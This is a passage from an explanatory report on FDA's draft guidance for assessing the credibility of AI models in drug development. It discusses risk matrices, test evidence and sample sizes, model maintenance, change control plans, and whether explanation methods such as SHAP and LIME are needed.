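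The ratings also depend on who gives them. FDA says that assessing model risk takes expertise and judgement from both the sponsor and the agency. One assessor might rate the influence of Drug B's model as low, and so the model risk as medium, because of the batch samples. Another might rate both as high because the samples would miss scattered underfilled vials. The sponsor has an incentive to prefer the lower rating, since it means less work.

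Risk matrices, which are grids that combine how often a hazard occurs with how severe it is, also have mathematical problems. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that typical matrices could correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They could give the same rating to hazards of very different sizes, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

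FDA's grid uses influence instead of frequency, but similar errors can occur. Suppose someone could measure influence from 0 to 1 and harm from 0 to 100, with each scale split into equal thirds for low, medium and high, and that the true risk is influence multiplied by harm. Two models might then compare as follows on the illustrative grid.

| | Influence | Harm | True risk | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
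| Model X | 0.7 (high) | 5 (low) | 3.5 | Medium |
| Model Y | 0.3 (low) | 60 (medium) | 18 | Low |

Model Y has about five times the risk of Model X but gets the lower rating. Filling in the grid differently would rank this pair correctly, but it could misrank others, because each cell covers a wide range of values.

Cox found that these grids can lead to worse decisions than chance when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that common hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Influence and consequence may also be negatively correlated, because companies and regulators are probably more willing to let a model decide alone when little is at stake, and more likely to insist on other evidence when a lot is. Many real models would then resemble X or Y, the kinds of case that the grid handles badly.

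The scale also doesn't distinguish between risks at the top. Suppose two models are each the only basis for a decision that could kill someone. One affects 20 participants in a trial, and the other affects every patient who takes the drug after approval. Both are rated high, which is the highest rating on the grid.

These faults are most serious when an organisation ranks many risks and spends its money on the highest-ranked ones first. A sponsor rates one model at a time and then discusses the evidence in detail, so ranking X and Y in the wrong order may do little damage. But FDA has to divide its reviewers' time among many models, and poor ratings could lead it to put that time into the wrong ones.

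Sponsors can sometimes replace the risk labels with a number. For Drug A, the sponsor has data from earlier trials, so it could state how many reactions outside hospital it would accept per 1,000 people sent home, and then test the model against that number. For a new drug with little data, such a number might be only a guess, and the label "high" would be more honest.

Cox advised using risk matrices with caution and explaining the judgements built into them. The written justifications in M15 follow that advice fairly closely. FDA's draft has no equally explicit rule that sponsors must justify each rating.

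### A starting point for discussion

The best argument for the matrix is that it gives the sponsor and the regulator something specific to disagree about. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, says the discussion a matrix prompts is sometimes more useful than the rating. He also warns that inexperienced or biased people can use matrices to produce misleading results.

FDA strongly encourages sponsors to discuss the rating with the agency early. At a minimum, they should bring the question of interest, the context of use, the model risk and a proposed plan for the evidence. FDA can then comment on both the rating and the plan. For Drug B, a reviewer could raise the problem of scattered underfilled vials before the manufacturer spent months testing the model to the wrong standard.

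Some uses of AI never get this early discussion. For software that helps monitor a drug's safety after approval, companies usually keep the paperwork and show it to FDA on request, for example during an inspection, so a company may use its own risk rating for a long time before anyone outside the company checks it.

FDA received more than 100 comments on its draft guidance, according to Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA's AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance*. The Pharma Letter's *Drugmakers call for clarity as FDA reviews AI use in drug development* reported that industry groups broadly supported a risk-based approach but found key parts too vague to use. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) wanted FDA to use influence and consequence, or something similar, for medical devices as well. FDA's device centre has since proposed a related grid for generative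 AI, with the system's autonomy on one axis, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

Several comments addressed what the rating should cover. According to Al-Faruque, the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy pointed out that both of FDA's examples involve direct risk to patients, although a model can also damage the information behind a regulatory decision. For instance, a model that measures tumours on scans might make an ineffective cancer drug look effective without hurting anyone in the trial. The definition of decision consequence can cover this case, since approving an ineffective drug would harm later patients. An example in the final guidance would make that clear.

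BIO, the biotechnology trade group, asked FDA to exempt companies from submitting a credibility plan and report for models with little or no risk. The exemption would save work on trivial uses, but it would also give companies a stronger reason to rate their own models as low-risk.

Rating risk is harder when one model's output becomes another's input. ACRO (2025), an association of companies that run clinical trials, noted that the draft doesn't say whether to rate such models separately or together. It wants sponsors to be free to choose an approach and explain it. Suppose one model extracts laboratory values from hospital records, and a second uses them to predict reactions to Drug A. If each model is right 95% of the time, their errors are unrelated, and an error in either one spoils the result, the pair is right only about 90% of the time. Rating them together seems safer, because the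 decision to send someone home depends on the final output, and the model that extracts the values could seem low-risk if rated alone.

The most common request was for more examples. CHPA (2025), which represents makers of non-prescription medicines, supported the framework for promoting transparency and consistency. But it found "model risk" unclear for models that inform a decision without determining it, such as those used to spot trends after a drug is on sale. It asked for a decision tree or tiers, with examples of low, medium and high risk. ACRO asked for anonymised cases from real submissions, including unsuccessful ones. These seem like the most useful additions FDA could make. Its two worked examples both have a high decision consequence, and neither has a medium influence rating, so sponsors have little guidance for the middle of the grid, where assessors are most likely to disagree.

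## What evidence shows that a model is credible for its task?

The sponsor of Drug A needs strong evidence for its model because the model is rated high risk, but the rating doesn't determine which evidence. In step 4 of its draft guidance, FDA lists evidence a sponsor might collect and asks the sponsor to put its choices in a written credibility assessment plan. FDA's two worked examples stop at step 3, because the right evidence depends on details of a drug programme that a short example can't cover. Any description of a plan for Drug A is therefore partly guesswork.

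### The model, its data and its training

The plan starts with the model's inputs and outputs, its architecture (the type of model, such as a neural network) and the reason for choosing that type. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) goes further in its 16 recommendations for models of physical systems, which include comparing each model with the alternatives. It cites a review of 76 papers on machine learning for fluid equations, in which 79% relied on a weak comparison to claim that they beat standard methods. The sponsor of Drug A could compare its model with a simple rule that uses one blood value. If the rule did as well, the sponsor would have little reason to use the model.

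FDA wants the training and tuning data to be relevant (with enough representative participants) and reliable (accurate, complete and traceable). The sponsor also explains where the labels came from. Drug A's earlier trials are an unusually good source of labels because staff probably recorded nearly every reaction during the 24 hours that each participant stayed in hospital. If some participants had gone home, staff might have missed a few reactions, and the model would have learned from labels that wrongly marked those people as safe.

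FDA's list also covers how the developers trained the model, what they did to stop it memorising its training examples, and whether they started from a model someone else had trained. These details help a reviewer find reasons why a good test result might be misleading, though they don't prove that the model works. Suppose one of Drug A's laboratory values came from a test that doctors ordered only after a participant felt unwell. The model would look very accurate on old records, but it would be useless before dosing, when nobody has had that test.

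### Test data that match the task

Test data can be independent of the training data and still be unsuitable. The sponsor of Drug A might test its model on a separate trial that used half the dose or enrolled only healthy volunteers. FDA therefore asks sponsors to explain how the test data apply to the context of use. If a sponsor used any of the same data for both development and testing, it has to justify that too.

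A test's reliability also depends on how the sponsor determined the correct answers. FDA calls this the reference method and wants a summary of how well it performs. For Drug B, the injectable medicine in vials, the manufacturer might weigh each test vial to find its true volume. If the scale is accurate only to within 2%, the test can't show that the camera system is accurate to within 1%.

FDA also asks how certain the model's predictions are, and suggests repeating measurements to find out. If two blood samples taken from the same person on the same morning often put that person in different risk groups, the sponsor has a problem that a single accuracy score would not reveal.

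### How many cases are enough

FDA wants a confidence interval with every performance estimate, because a small test can give a good score by luck. In the earlier example, Drug A's model flagged 45 of the 50 people who had the reaction, a sensitivity of 90% with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. The true miss rate could therefore be more than twice the observed 10%.

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If a model's true miss rate is m, the chance that it misses none of n cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

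Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| True cases tested, with no misses | Upper 95% limit on the miss rate |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Sensitivity is 100% in all three tests, but a model that misses nearly one case in ten could still have produced the first result. One miss among the 300 cases would raise the limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%. True cases can also be slow to collect. If 5% of participants have the reaction, a sponsor needs about 600 participants to find 30 cases and about 6,000 to find 300.

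By the same formula, a higher model risk requires more evidence. With the harm ratios invented earlier for Drug A, the share of cleared people who have the reaction should stay below 5% if everyone remains on the ward, and below 0.1% if cleared people go home. To show this with 95% confidence, the sponsor would need 59 cleared participants for the ward, or 2,995 for going home, with no reactions among them. In the earlier example, five of the 765 people the model cleared had the reaction, which gives an upper limit of about 1.4%, low enough for the ward.

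FDA doesn't set sample sizes like these, and few sponsors of a new drug could find 2,995 suitable participants before the trial in which they want to use the model. The calculation also accounts only for random variation. It assumes that the people in the test resemble those on whom the sponsor will use the model, so 3,000 cases from one hospital could still be weak evidence of how well the model works at another.

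### Testing the doctor and the model together

FDA wants a joint test of the doctor and the model whenever a person reviews the outputs. Such a test can reveal problems that separate tests miss. Suppose the model misses five of 50 reactions and the doctor catches three of those, leaving two. The doctor might also overrule the model on two people it had correctly flagged and send them home. The team would then miss four reactions, only one fewer than the model alone.

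FDA leaves the design of such a test to the sponsor. The sponsor could give doctors the records of past participants along with the model's predictions, ask whom they would send home, and count how many of those people had a reaction. The doctors should have as much time per case as they would in the trial, because they may catch errors in ten minutes that they would miss in one.

### The report and the five options

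After carrying out the plan (step 5), the sponsor writes a credibility assessment report (step 6) with the results and any deviations from the plan. The deviations matter because, for example, a sponsor that planned to use one cut-off but reports results for another may have tried several and kept the best. The sponsor can include the report in a submission or keep it on file for an inspection, and FDA wants to discuss early on which it will do.

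If the sponsor or FDA concludes in step 7 that the evidence is too weak for the model risk, the draft lists five options.

| FDA's option | What it could mean for Drug A |
| --- | --- |
| Add other evidence, which lowers the model's influence | Participants go home only if a laboratory test also clears them |
| Test more rigorously or add development data | The sponsor adds participants from another trial |
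| Introduce controls that reduce the risk | Participants sent home stay near the hospital, and a nurse phones every two hours |
| Change the modelling approach | The sponsor tries a different type of model |
| Reject or revise the context of use | The model only guides how often nurses check on people on the ward |

The first, third and last options can leave the model as it was and change the task around it. They may often be the cheapest way to an acceptable result. The other two lead to a new version or a new test, and here a sponsor can easily fool itself. If it tests the new version on the data that the old one failed on, it is using those data to choose between versions. This makes them tuning data, so the sponsor needs a fresh set for the final test.

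### What carries over from engineering simulation

ASME wrote the detailed tests in its V&V 40 standard for physics-based models. *Extending Credibility Assessment of In Silico Medicine Predictors to Machine Learning Predictors* (Viceconti, Lanubile and colleagues, 2025) concludes that those tests could also work for learned models, with one large exception.

| | Physics-based simulation | Learned model |
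| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification: does the software compute what it should? | Engineers compare results with known solutions and refine the calculation to see if the error shrinks | Developers check the code and see whether results change with different training settings |
| Validation: do results match reality? | Engineers compare predictions with experiments | Developers compare predictions with test data |
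| Uncertainty: how much do errors in the inputs matter? | Engineers vary the inputs within their measurement error | Developers do the same |
| Applicability: do the tests cover the intended use? | Known laws give some support in conditions nobody has tested | Only the test data give support |

Machine learning has a weaker counterpart to the verification of simulations. Jakeman and colleagues explain that theory often predicts how fast a simulation's error should shrink as engineers divide the structure into smaller pieces. If the error shrinks more slowly, the code may have a bug. Most neural networks have no known rate for comparison. Their error can also stop shrinking because training has settled on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best available.

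A learned model has two extra sources of error: the particular examples in its training data and the training procedure, which often starts from random settings. Jakeman and colleagues recommend training the model several times with different samples and random starts, then reporting how much the error varies. They consider the usual practice of reporting a single score on held-out data insufficient. Developers can also create artificial data from a model whose settings they know and check whether training recovers those settings.

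The exception is applicability. Viceconti and colleagues argue that engineers know from the laws behind a physics-based model which inputs determine the result, so two patients with the same inputs should get the same result in any hospital. Nothing guarantees this for a learned model, because a factor that nobody recorded may also affect the outcome. They conclude that a learned model is credible only for the conditions under which someone has tested it.

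If the sponsor of Drug A doubles the dose, an equation for how fast the body clears the drug gives some reason to expect a particular blood level. The equation could still be wrong, for instance if the liver can't keep up, but a pharmacologist would know to look for that. A machine-learning model trained only on data from the old dose gives no comparable reason to trust its prediction at the new one.

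The contrast is less sharp in practice. Viceconti and colleagues concede that many physics-based models of the body ignore large parts of human physiology, so they may also miss important factors. Engineers also often build simulations because they have no data for the situation that interests them. Jakeman and colleagues give the example of a Greenland glacier. Scientists can check a model against the glacier's movements over the past decade, but they want to know how much ice it will have lost by 2100. Researchers have made progress in estimating the error of such forecasts when a learned component sits inside reliable physical equations, but doing so for purely learned models remains a research problem.

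### A test on hip fractures

Viceconti and colleagues tried their approach on a model that predicts how much a person's thigh bone would deform in a sideways fall. The model imitates a physics-based simulation that already estimates this from CT scans. The researchers trained the model on 80% of their simulated cases and tested it on the other 20%.

For verification, they fed the model up to about 1,000 random combinations of inputs to check that it always returned an answer. They also changed inputs by 1% to see whether the predictions jumped. To measure uncertainty, they varied each input by roughly its measurement error, such as one degree for the angle of impact. The largest error in the test set was 1,282 microstrains (a microstrain is a deformation of one part in a million), just under the limit of 1,300.

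The model passed narrowly, and a larger test set might have produced an error above the limit, because the largest error tends to grow with the size of the test set. The errors averaged close to zero but rose with the true strain (correlation 0.57), so the average does not show the bias at high strains, where bones are most likely to break. Viceconti and colleagues attribute this pattern to the simulation's simplified treatment of bone, but that seems unlikely because the simulation itself supplied the "true" values.

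Applicability was also easy to show in this example because the researchers could run the simulation for any combination of inputs and so cover the whole range of use. A sponsor with data from real patients can't do that. Their analysis covers only models that predict a continuous quantity, so it leaves out the choice between low and high risk in the Drug A case, although the same questions would arise there.

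### One framework for every field

An ASME subcommittee, VVUQ 70, is trying to write a credibility framework for machine-learning models in general. Its chair is Joshua Kaizer, an engineer at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The main difficulty, which he describes in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, is that a framework that applies to every field may be too vague to help with any particular model. It also isn't obvious what makes machine learning a special case, since engineers have fitted models to data for more than a century.

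Kaizer's proposal covers only models that predict physical values. It would probably cover Drug B's model, which estimates the fill level of a vial, but not Drug A's, which sorts people into risk groups. Kaizer treats a physics-based model as a data-driven model about which people know more than the data show. This fits well with the argument of Viceconti and colleagues, since the extra knowledge is what supports predictions in untested conditions.

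Kaizer also objects that most existing frameworks were developed in response to past mistakes and may therefore miss new ones. The proposed framework starts instead from axioms that any credible model must satisfy, and a model is judged by whether its developer can reasonably show that each one holds. The approach is appealing, but someone who knows the field still has to decide what counts as a reasonable demonstration. The subcommittee's work was continuing in 2026, when ASME's *In-Person Committee Meeting Schedule* listed a session for it in May.

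FDA avoids the difficulty by offering a general list and leaving the selection to the sponsor and the agency's reviewers. As a result, the draft is usable for both Drug A and Drug B, but two sponsors with similar models could supply quite different evidence.

### Monitoring and retesting

Most models covered by FDA's draft are used once, on fixed data, for a particular submission. Others stay in use for years, especially in manufacturing, where inputs can drift and some models can change without human intervention. For these, FDA asks for life cycle maintenance, planned work to keep a model suitable for its context of use. Maintenance also applies to computational models outside machine learning. ASME's guide VVUQ 50.1 covers computational models in manufacturing from their first requirements to their retirement.

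A maintenance plan states which performance measures the manufacturer will track, how often it will check them, and what will trigger a retest. FDA wants more frequent checks and more detail for riskier models. The manufacturer keeps the full plan in the factory's quality system and puts a summary in its application to market the drug. After a change, the manufacturer may have to retrain the model and repeat parts of the original assessment. If the change affects performance, the manufacturer also has to report the change to FDA in line with the regulations.

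For Drug B, sensible triggers would include a new camera, a new supplier of glass vials, and growing disagreement between the model's results and the volumes measured in each batch sample. The samples are especially useful because they provide measured volumes to check the model against in every batch.

Drug A is harder to monitor. Reactions among cleared participants are rare, and they happen at home, where staff may learn of them late. Suppose the true rate among people sent home has risen to 0.5%, five times the limit. In a trial that sends 200 people home, there is still a 37% chance that nobody has a reaction and the model looks perfect. The sponsor therefore can't rely on bad outcomes alone and also needs triggers that respond to signs that the inputs have changed, such as a new laboratory analyser or a sudden change in the share of participants the model clears.

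This kind of monitoring covers only the places where a model is already in use. Viceconti and colleagues also want developers to retest models periodically on data from widely different settings, which might reveal factors missing from the model. They would make this retesting a condition of approval, with part of it done after the product is on the market.

### Changes agreed in advance

Retesting may show that a model needs an update, and updating a medical device can require FDA's permission. In the US, a manufacturer generally has to make a new submission before a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This could discourage manufacturers from retraining their models, even when retraining would help patients. In December 2022, Congress responded by allowing predetermined change control plans, in which FDA authorises planned changes in advance. FDA's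 current advice is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, published in final form in August 2025.

In each plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. According to Healthcare Dive, the changes must be specific and testable and stay within the device's intended use.

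A company that sells software for retinal screening might plan to retrain its model every year with photographs from new cameras. It could promise to release a new version only if sensitivity stays above 95% on photographs from clinics that supplied no training data. The company could release a version that met this requirement without asking FDA again, but would have to keep the old version if the new one fell short. Teaching the software to detect glaucoma, a different eye disease, would probably need a new submission because it changes the intended use.

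Under an earlier version of FDA's guidance, from December 2024, a manufacturer probably needs a new submission for a significant change that its plan doesn't cover or that fails the agreed tests. Selling the changed device without one would generally break the law, and FDA could seize the device or ask a court for an injunction. The plan can cover both automatic and manual updates to a model. The labelling should tell users that updates may change how the device performs.

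Most new devices in the US reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version of the older one that existed before any changes under the plan. This rule guards against a slow decline through many small changes, because unreviewed updates can't become the standard for the next device.

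Under these plans, patients may use a version of a model that no one at FDA has examined, although the agency has examined the test that the version had to pass. This is reasonable if the test is good, but it makes the quality of the test data even more important than in an ordinary submission. A company that uses the same test photographs every year will gradually favour versions that happen to suit those photographs.

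Drug manufacturers can similarly agree with FDA in advance on how they will manage certain changes to a manufacturing process, including changes to a model. FDA points them to an international guideline, ICH Q12, for making these agreements, which can specify the changes they may make without first making a submission.

### Use outside the accepted context

People can also use an unchanged model in a new context. After Drug A's approval, a hospital might want to use the sponsor's model to decide which patients can go home after a dose. Much of the existing evidence would still be useful, including the code checks and the description of the training. But the hospital's patients are likely to be older than the trial participants and to take more medicines, so the hospital would need new test data and a new risk rating.

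Viceconti and colleagues suggest that developers start with a narrow context of use, which they can support with a modest amount of test data. After approval, they can collect more data and apply to widen the context. This would bring useful models to patients sooner, but it would work only if users respected the narrow context. A change control plan does not ensure that, because it governs only what the manufacturer changes.

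Software can enforce some of the limits by rejecting inputs outside the range of the test data. Viceconti and colleagues define a learned model's region of validity this way, using the lowest and highest values of each input. This check can miss new combinations of inputs when each value is within its range. Ten inputs, each divided into low, medium and high, have 59,049 possible combinations, and a test on 1,000 people can cover fewer than 2% of them. A range check also can't detect factors that aren't among the model's inputs. If Drug A's model has no input for other medicines, it will give the same confident prediction whether or not a patient takes one that makes the reaction more likely.

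## Does a credible model have to be explainable?

If the doctors in Drug A's trial could see how the model reached its predictions, they might notice that it ignores other medicines. People often hope explanations will reveal mistakes like this that tests have missed. But a model can also pass demanding tests without anyone knowing why it works. The main frameworks for medicines all allow such black boxes, models whose workings are secret or too complicated for a person to follow. They differ in how much explanation they call for, and when.

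### What the frameworks ask for

FDA acknowledges in its draft that it may be hard to understand how a model reaches its conclusions. Its remedy is "methodological transparency", meaning that the sponsor describes how it developed the model, including the model's features (the measurable properties it uses, such as age or a blood value) and how the developers chose them. FDA does not ask for the reasons behind an individual output in any of the seven steps. The closest it comes is asking how uncertain the outputs are, because this helps people interpret them. Under the draft, the sponsor of Drug A could therefore send someone home because of a prediction that nobody could explain, if the evidence of performance was strong enough.

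FDA officials have disagreed about whether a credible model has to be explainable. Officials from the drug and biologics centres said that unexplainable models could be acceptable, according to Citeline's *US FDA Opinions Vary On AI's Black Box Issues*. Hilary Marston, then the chief medical officer, thought a black box could cause problems because reviewers like to redo the analyses in an application. That sounds more like a concern about access than about explainability. Reviewers can rerun a neural network without understanding it if they have the sponsor's software and data, but they can't rerun even a simple model that the sponsor keeps secret.

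In their joint principles of January 2026, EMA and FDA ask developers to follow best practice in model design, "considering interpretability, explainability, and predictive performance". They don't say which should take priority if the three conflict.

EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) states that "the use of transparent models is preferred". A developer may use a black box if it can show that interpretable models have "unsatisfactory performance or robustness". It must then supply details of the model's design, training and testing, and a plan for managing the risks of not understanding it. EMA also wants developers to use explanation methods "whenever possible", for the model as a whole and for individual outputs once the model is in use. The sponsor of Drug A would first have to try an interpretable model, such as a points score, and could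 use a neural network if the score missed too many reactions.

The draft European rules for AI in medicines manufacturing are more specific. The text is *Annex 22* (July 2025), from PIC/S, an international association of medicine inspectorates. It applies to models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, so it would probably cover the camera system for Drug B. During testing, the system should "capture and record the features in the test data" that contributed to a decision, such as rejecting a vial. Someone then reviews whether these are "relevant and appropriate features" before the company approves the test results. This requirement covers only testing, so the manufacturer wouldn't have to explain every rejected vial in daily production.

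Under the annex's separate section on confidence, the system should log a confidence score for each test prediction, where applicable. If the score is very low, the manufacturer should consider having the model answer "undecided". For Drug B, an employee could weigh the undecided vials. Confidence scores can be wrong too, but they are easier to check than explanations. If the model is 99% confident about each of 10,000 vials, about 100 of those answers should be wrong, and the manufacturer can count them.

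IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) reports that Annex 22 was still a consultation draft in October 2026. The final version may differ, although the main argument so far has been about the draft's exclusion of generative AI from critical uses. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reported that EMA was reassessing that exclusion.

Chemical regulators faced the question two decades earlier. Toxicologists use models called (Q)SARs, short for (quantitative) structure-activity relationships, to predict from a molecule's structure whether it is harmful. In its *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004), the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists five things that should accompany such a model. The last is "a mechanistic interpretation, if possible", meaning an account of how the chemistry could cause the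 effect, for instance because part of the molecule reacts with DNA. The OECD explains in a note that it wants developers to look for a mechanism and document what they find, but doesn't want regulators to reject models without a mechanistic interpretation.

The OECD's later guide for regulators, the *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), also includes a check on whether developers proposed the mechanism before or after building the model. This check is useful because people can invent a plausible explanation for almost any pattern once they have seen it.

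### How SHAP and LIME work

EMA and PIC/S both name two feature attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) uses a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. The team members are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between one prediction and the average prediction.

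Suppose Drug A's model uses only age and a liver enzyme, and predicts these risks of a reaction:

| | Normal enzyme level | High enzyme level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 65 | 1% | 1% |
| 65 or over | 1% | 17% |

If a quarter of participants fall into each group, the average prediction is 5%. An older participant with a high enzyme level has a predicted risk of 17%. Someone who learns only the participant's age would expect a prediction of 9%, halfway between 1% and 17%. Age therefore adds 4 percentage points, and learning the enzyme level then adds 8. In the opposite order, the enzyme level adds 4 points and age adds 8. SHAP averages the two orders and gives each input 6 points, which add to the 5% average to make 17%.

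The arithmetic is right, but a doctor could easily conclude that being older adds 6 points by itself. In this model, age adds nothing unless the enzyme level is also high. For an older participant with a normal enzyme level, SHAP gives +2 points for age and −6 for the enzyme, even though the model would predict 1% for that person at any age.

Real models have more inputs, and ten inputs have 3,628,800 possible orders, so the software usually has to approximate. When inputs are correlated, some versions of SHAP test combinations of values that rarely occur in real people, while others can give credit to an input that the model never uses, because it is correlated with one that the model does use.

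LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) makes slightly altered copies of a case, runs them through the model, and fits a simple formula, usually a straight line, to the results. Suppose another version of the model predicts a 2% risk for enzyme levels below 100 and 12% for levels of 100 or more, and a participant has a level of 95. If the software tries levels of 91, 95 and 99, it gets 2% each time, so the enzyme seems not to matter. If it tries 85, 95 and 105 and gives them equal weight, the line rises by half a percentage point per unit and gives 5.3% at 95, although the model predicts 2%. Neither line shows the jump at 100, which is probably what a doctor would most want to know.

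An explanation can fit loosely even when the model is simple. Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019), in *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, use the example of a small decision tree that predicts which credit card customers will default. A LIME formula for a group of risky customers accounted for 73% of the variation in the tree's predictions, which they considered a fairly good fit.

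Explanation methods can also contradict each other. Data scientists have no reliable way to choose between conflicting explanations and often prefer the one that matches their intuition, according to research reviewed by O'Shaughnessy (2023) in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*. An attribution that describes the model perfectly may still reveal little about the disease. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a 2026 review, notes that SHAP and LIME do not by themselves establish biological mechanisms or causes. If another medicine causes both the reaction to Drug A and the high enzyme level, SHAP may attribute the prediction entirely to the enzyme level, even though lowering it would not prevent the reaction.

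### Four jobs for an explanation

How much these faults matter depends on what people want the explanation for. Developers debugging a model can tolerate some wrong explanations because they can test each one. In an earlier example, Drug A's model relied on a laboratory test that doctors ordered only after a participant felt unwell. SHAP would probably rank that test as the most important input, and someone would ask why. Similarly, a heat map might show that Drug B's camera system was relying on the label instead of the surface of the liquid.

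A good explanation can also lower people's trust in a model. Hall and colleagues used SHAP on a more complex model of credit card defaults and found that the model depended too heavily on whether the customer's latest payment was late. It often failed to predict defaults by people who had just paid on time. They described the model as explainable but probably not trustworthy.

To check a single output, a user needs an explanation that is correct for that case and enough independent knowledge to judge it. Toxicologists often have that knowledge. Drug companies can use two complementary (Q)SAR systems to show that an impurity is unlikely to cause mutations, and an expert may have to review the results when the systems disagree. This review becomes easier as the systems provide more information, according to *Interpreting neural network models for toxicity prediction by extracting learned chemical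 features* (2024). If a model flags a molecule because of one fragment, a chemist may know whether that fragment is dangerous.

A doctor who learns that an enzyme added 6 points to a patient's risk from Drug A has much less knowledge to check that explanation against, because the drug is new. US device law still takes into account whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. Experiments have tested whether explanations help clinicians catch errors.

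There are other ways to check an output. Under the OECD's framework, assessors look at how well a model performed on similar substances and whether the new substance is within the range the model was built for. A doctor could likewise check how often Drug A's model was right for the 50 most similar participants in earlier trials.

The person affected by a decision may want reasons too, and US lenders must give them when refusing credit. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) identify four purposes of giving reasons in law: better decisions, a fair chance to challenge them, respect for the people involved, and greater authority for the decision-maker. They argue that machine explanations fail at the first three. A judge who must write down reasons may think harder about the case, but using another program to explain a model's output afterwards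 doesn't improve that output. Explanations can serve the fourth purpose very well, which is dangerous if they persuade people to accept wrong decisions.

This argument goes a little too far. A correct list of the main factors lets someone point out an error in their record, such as a medicine they no longer take. Still, a participant sent home because of Drug A's model probably has more urgent questions that SHAP can't answer, such as how often the model is wrong and which symptoms mean they should come back. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, similarly argue that current concepts of explainability don't serve patients' interests.

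Auditors need to see patterns across many outputs, along with records of the data, the model versions and the errors. Explanations could help them. For example, a change in which inputs drive Drug A's predictions might reveal data drift earlier than a rise in reactions would. But someone outside the company has to see the results. O'Shaughnessy warns that when only developers use explanations, the same company produces the information, judges it and decides what to do about it.

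Audit matters in every regulated use, but the importance of the other jobs varies:

| Context of use | An explanation matters most for | It matters least for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drug A: the model alone decides who goes home | Finding faults, because nobody will catch them later | Checking outputs, because nobody reviews them |
| Drug A: a doctor makes the final decision | Checking outputs | Giving reasons, because the doctor can give their own |
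| Drug B: a camera checks every vial | Finding faults | Giving reasons, because the decision is about a vial |
| Toxicity models for an impurity | Checking outputs when the models disagree | Giving reasons, because the decision is about a chemical |

Explanations also have drawbacks. They take time to design and use, and Hall and colleagues cite research in which publishing explanations alongside predictions made it easier for attackers to extract sensitive training data. In *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020) conclude that the drawbacks may outweigh the benefits if a model has no significant impact or has already been shown to work well enough.

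### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that explaining black boxes is the wrong goal when the stakes are high. She points out that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, because people could use the explanation instead. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user can't tell which.

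An explanation can predict a model's outputs well while misdescribing how the model works. COMPAS is a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only things correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. This shows that the formula was poor evidence of how COMPAS works, though it doesn't show that COMPAS is fair.

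This is a strong objection to using SHAP or LIME to check a single output. It is a weaker objection to using them to find faults, because explanations that are right nine times out of ten could be very helpful for that.

Rudin's alternative is to build models that people can read in the first place. Rudin calls it a myth that such models must be less accurate, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. A model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Simple models also reduce the risk of typing errors because they need fewer entries. If staff get each entry wrong 1% of the time, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with fewer than 10% of forms with ten entries.

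Rudin also worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the results, finding errors in the data and fixing them.

Drug A's model uses baseline characteristics and laboratory values, the kind of data on which Rudin expects simple models to do well, so the sponsor would have little excuse for not trying one. The case for simple models is weaker with photographs of vials or retinas, which don't come with predefined variables. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but thinks developers can build some interpretability into deep-learning models too.

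Rudin also argues that people can combine a readable model with facts it doesn't include. A doctor who knows that a participant takes another medicine could see that the score doesn't account for it. But a list of inputs, which FDA already asks for, would reveal the same omission, and the doctor couldn't work out from either the list or the score how much the other medicine adds to the risk.

Some of the harm that Rudin attributes to black boxes also has a simpler cause, inadequate testing. Rudin mentions pollution models that reported heavily polluted air as safe to breathe. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, describes how Google replaced the US government's air quality index with another company's black box during the 2018 California wildfires. Comparing a model's results with readings from official air monitors could have exposed its errors without any explanation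 of how it worked.

### The case for demonstrated reliability

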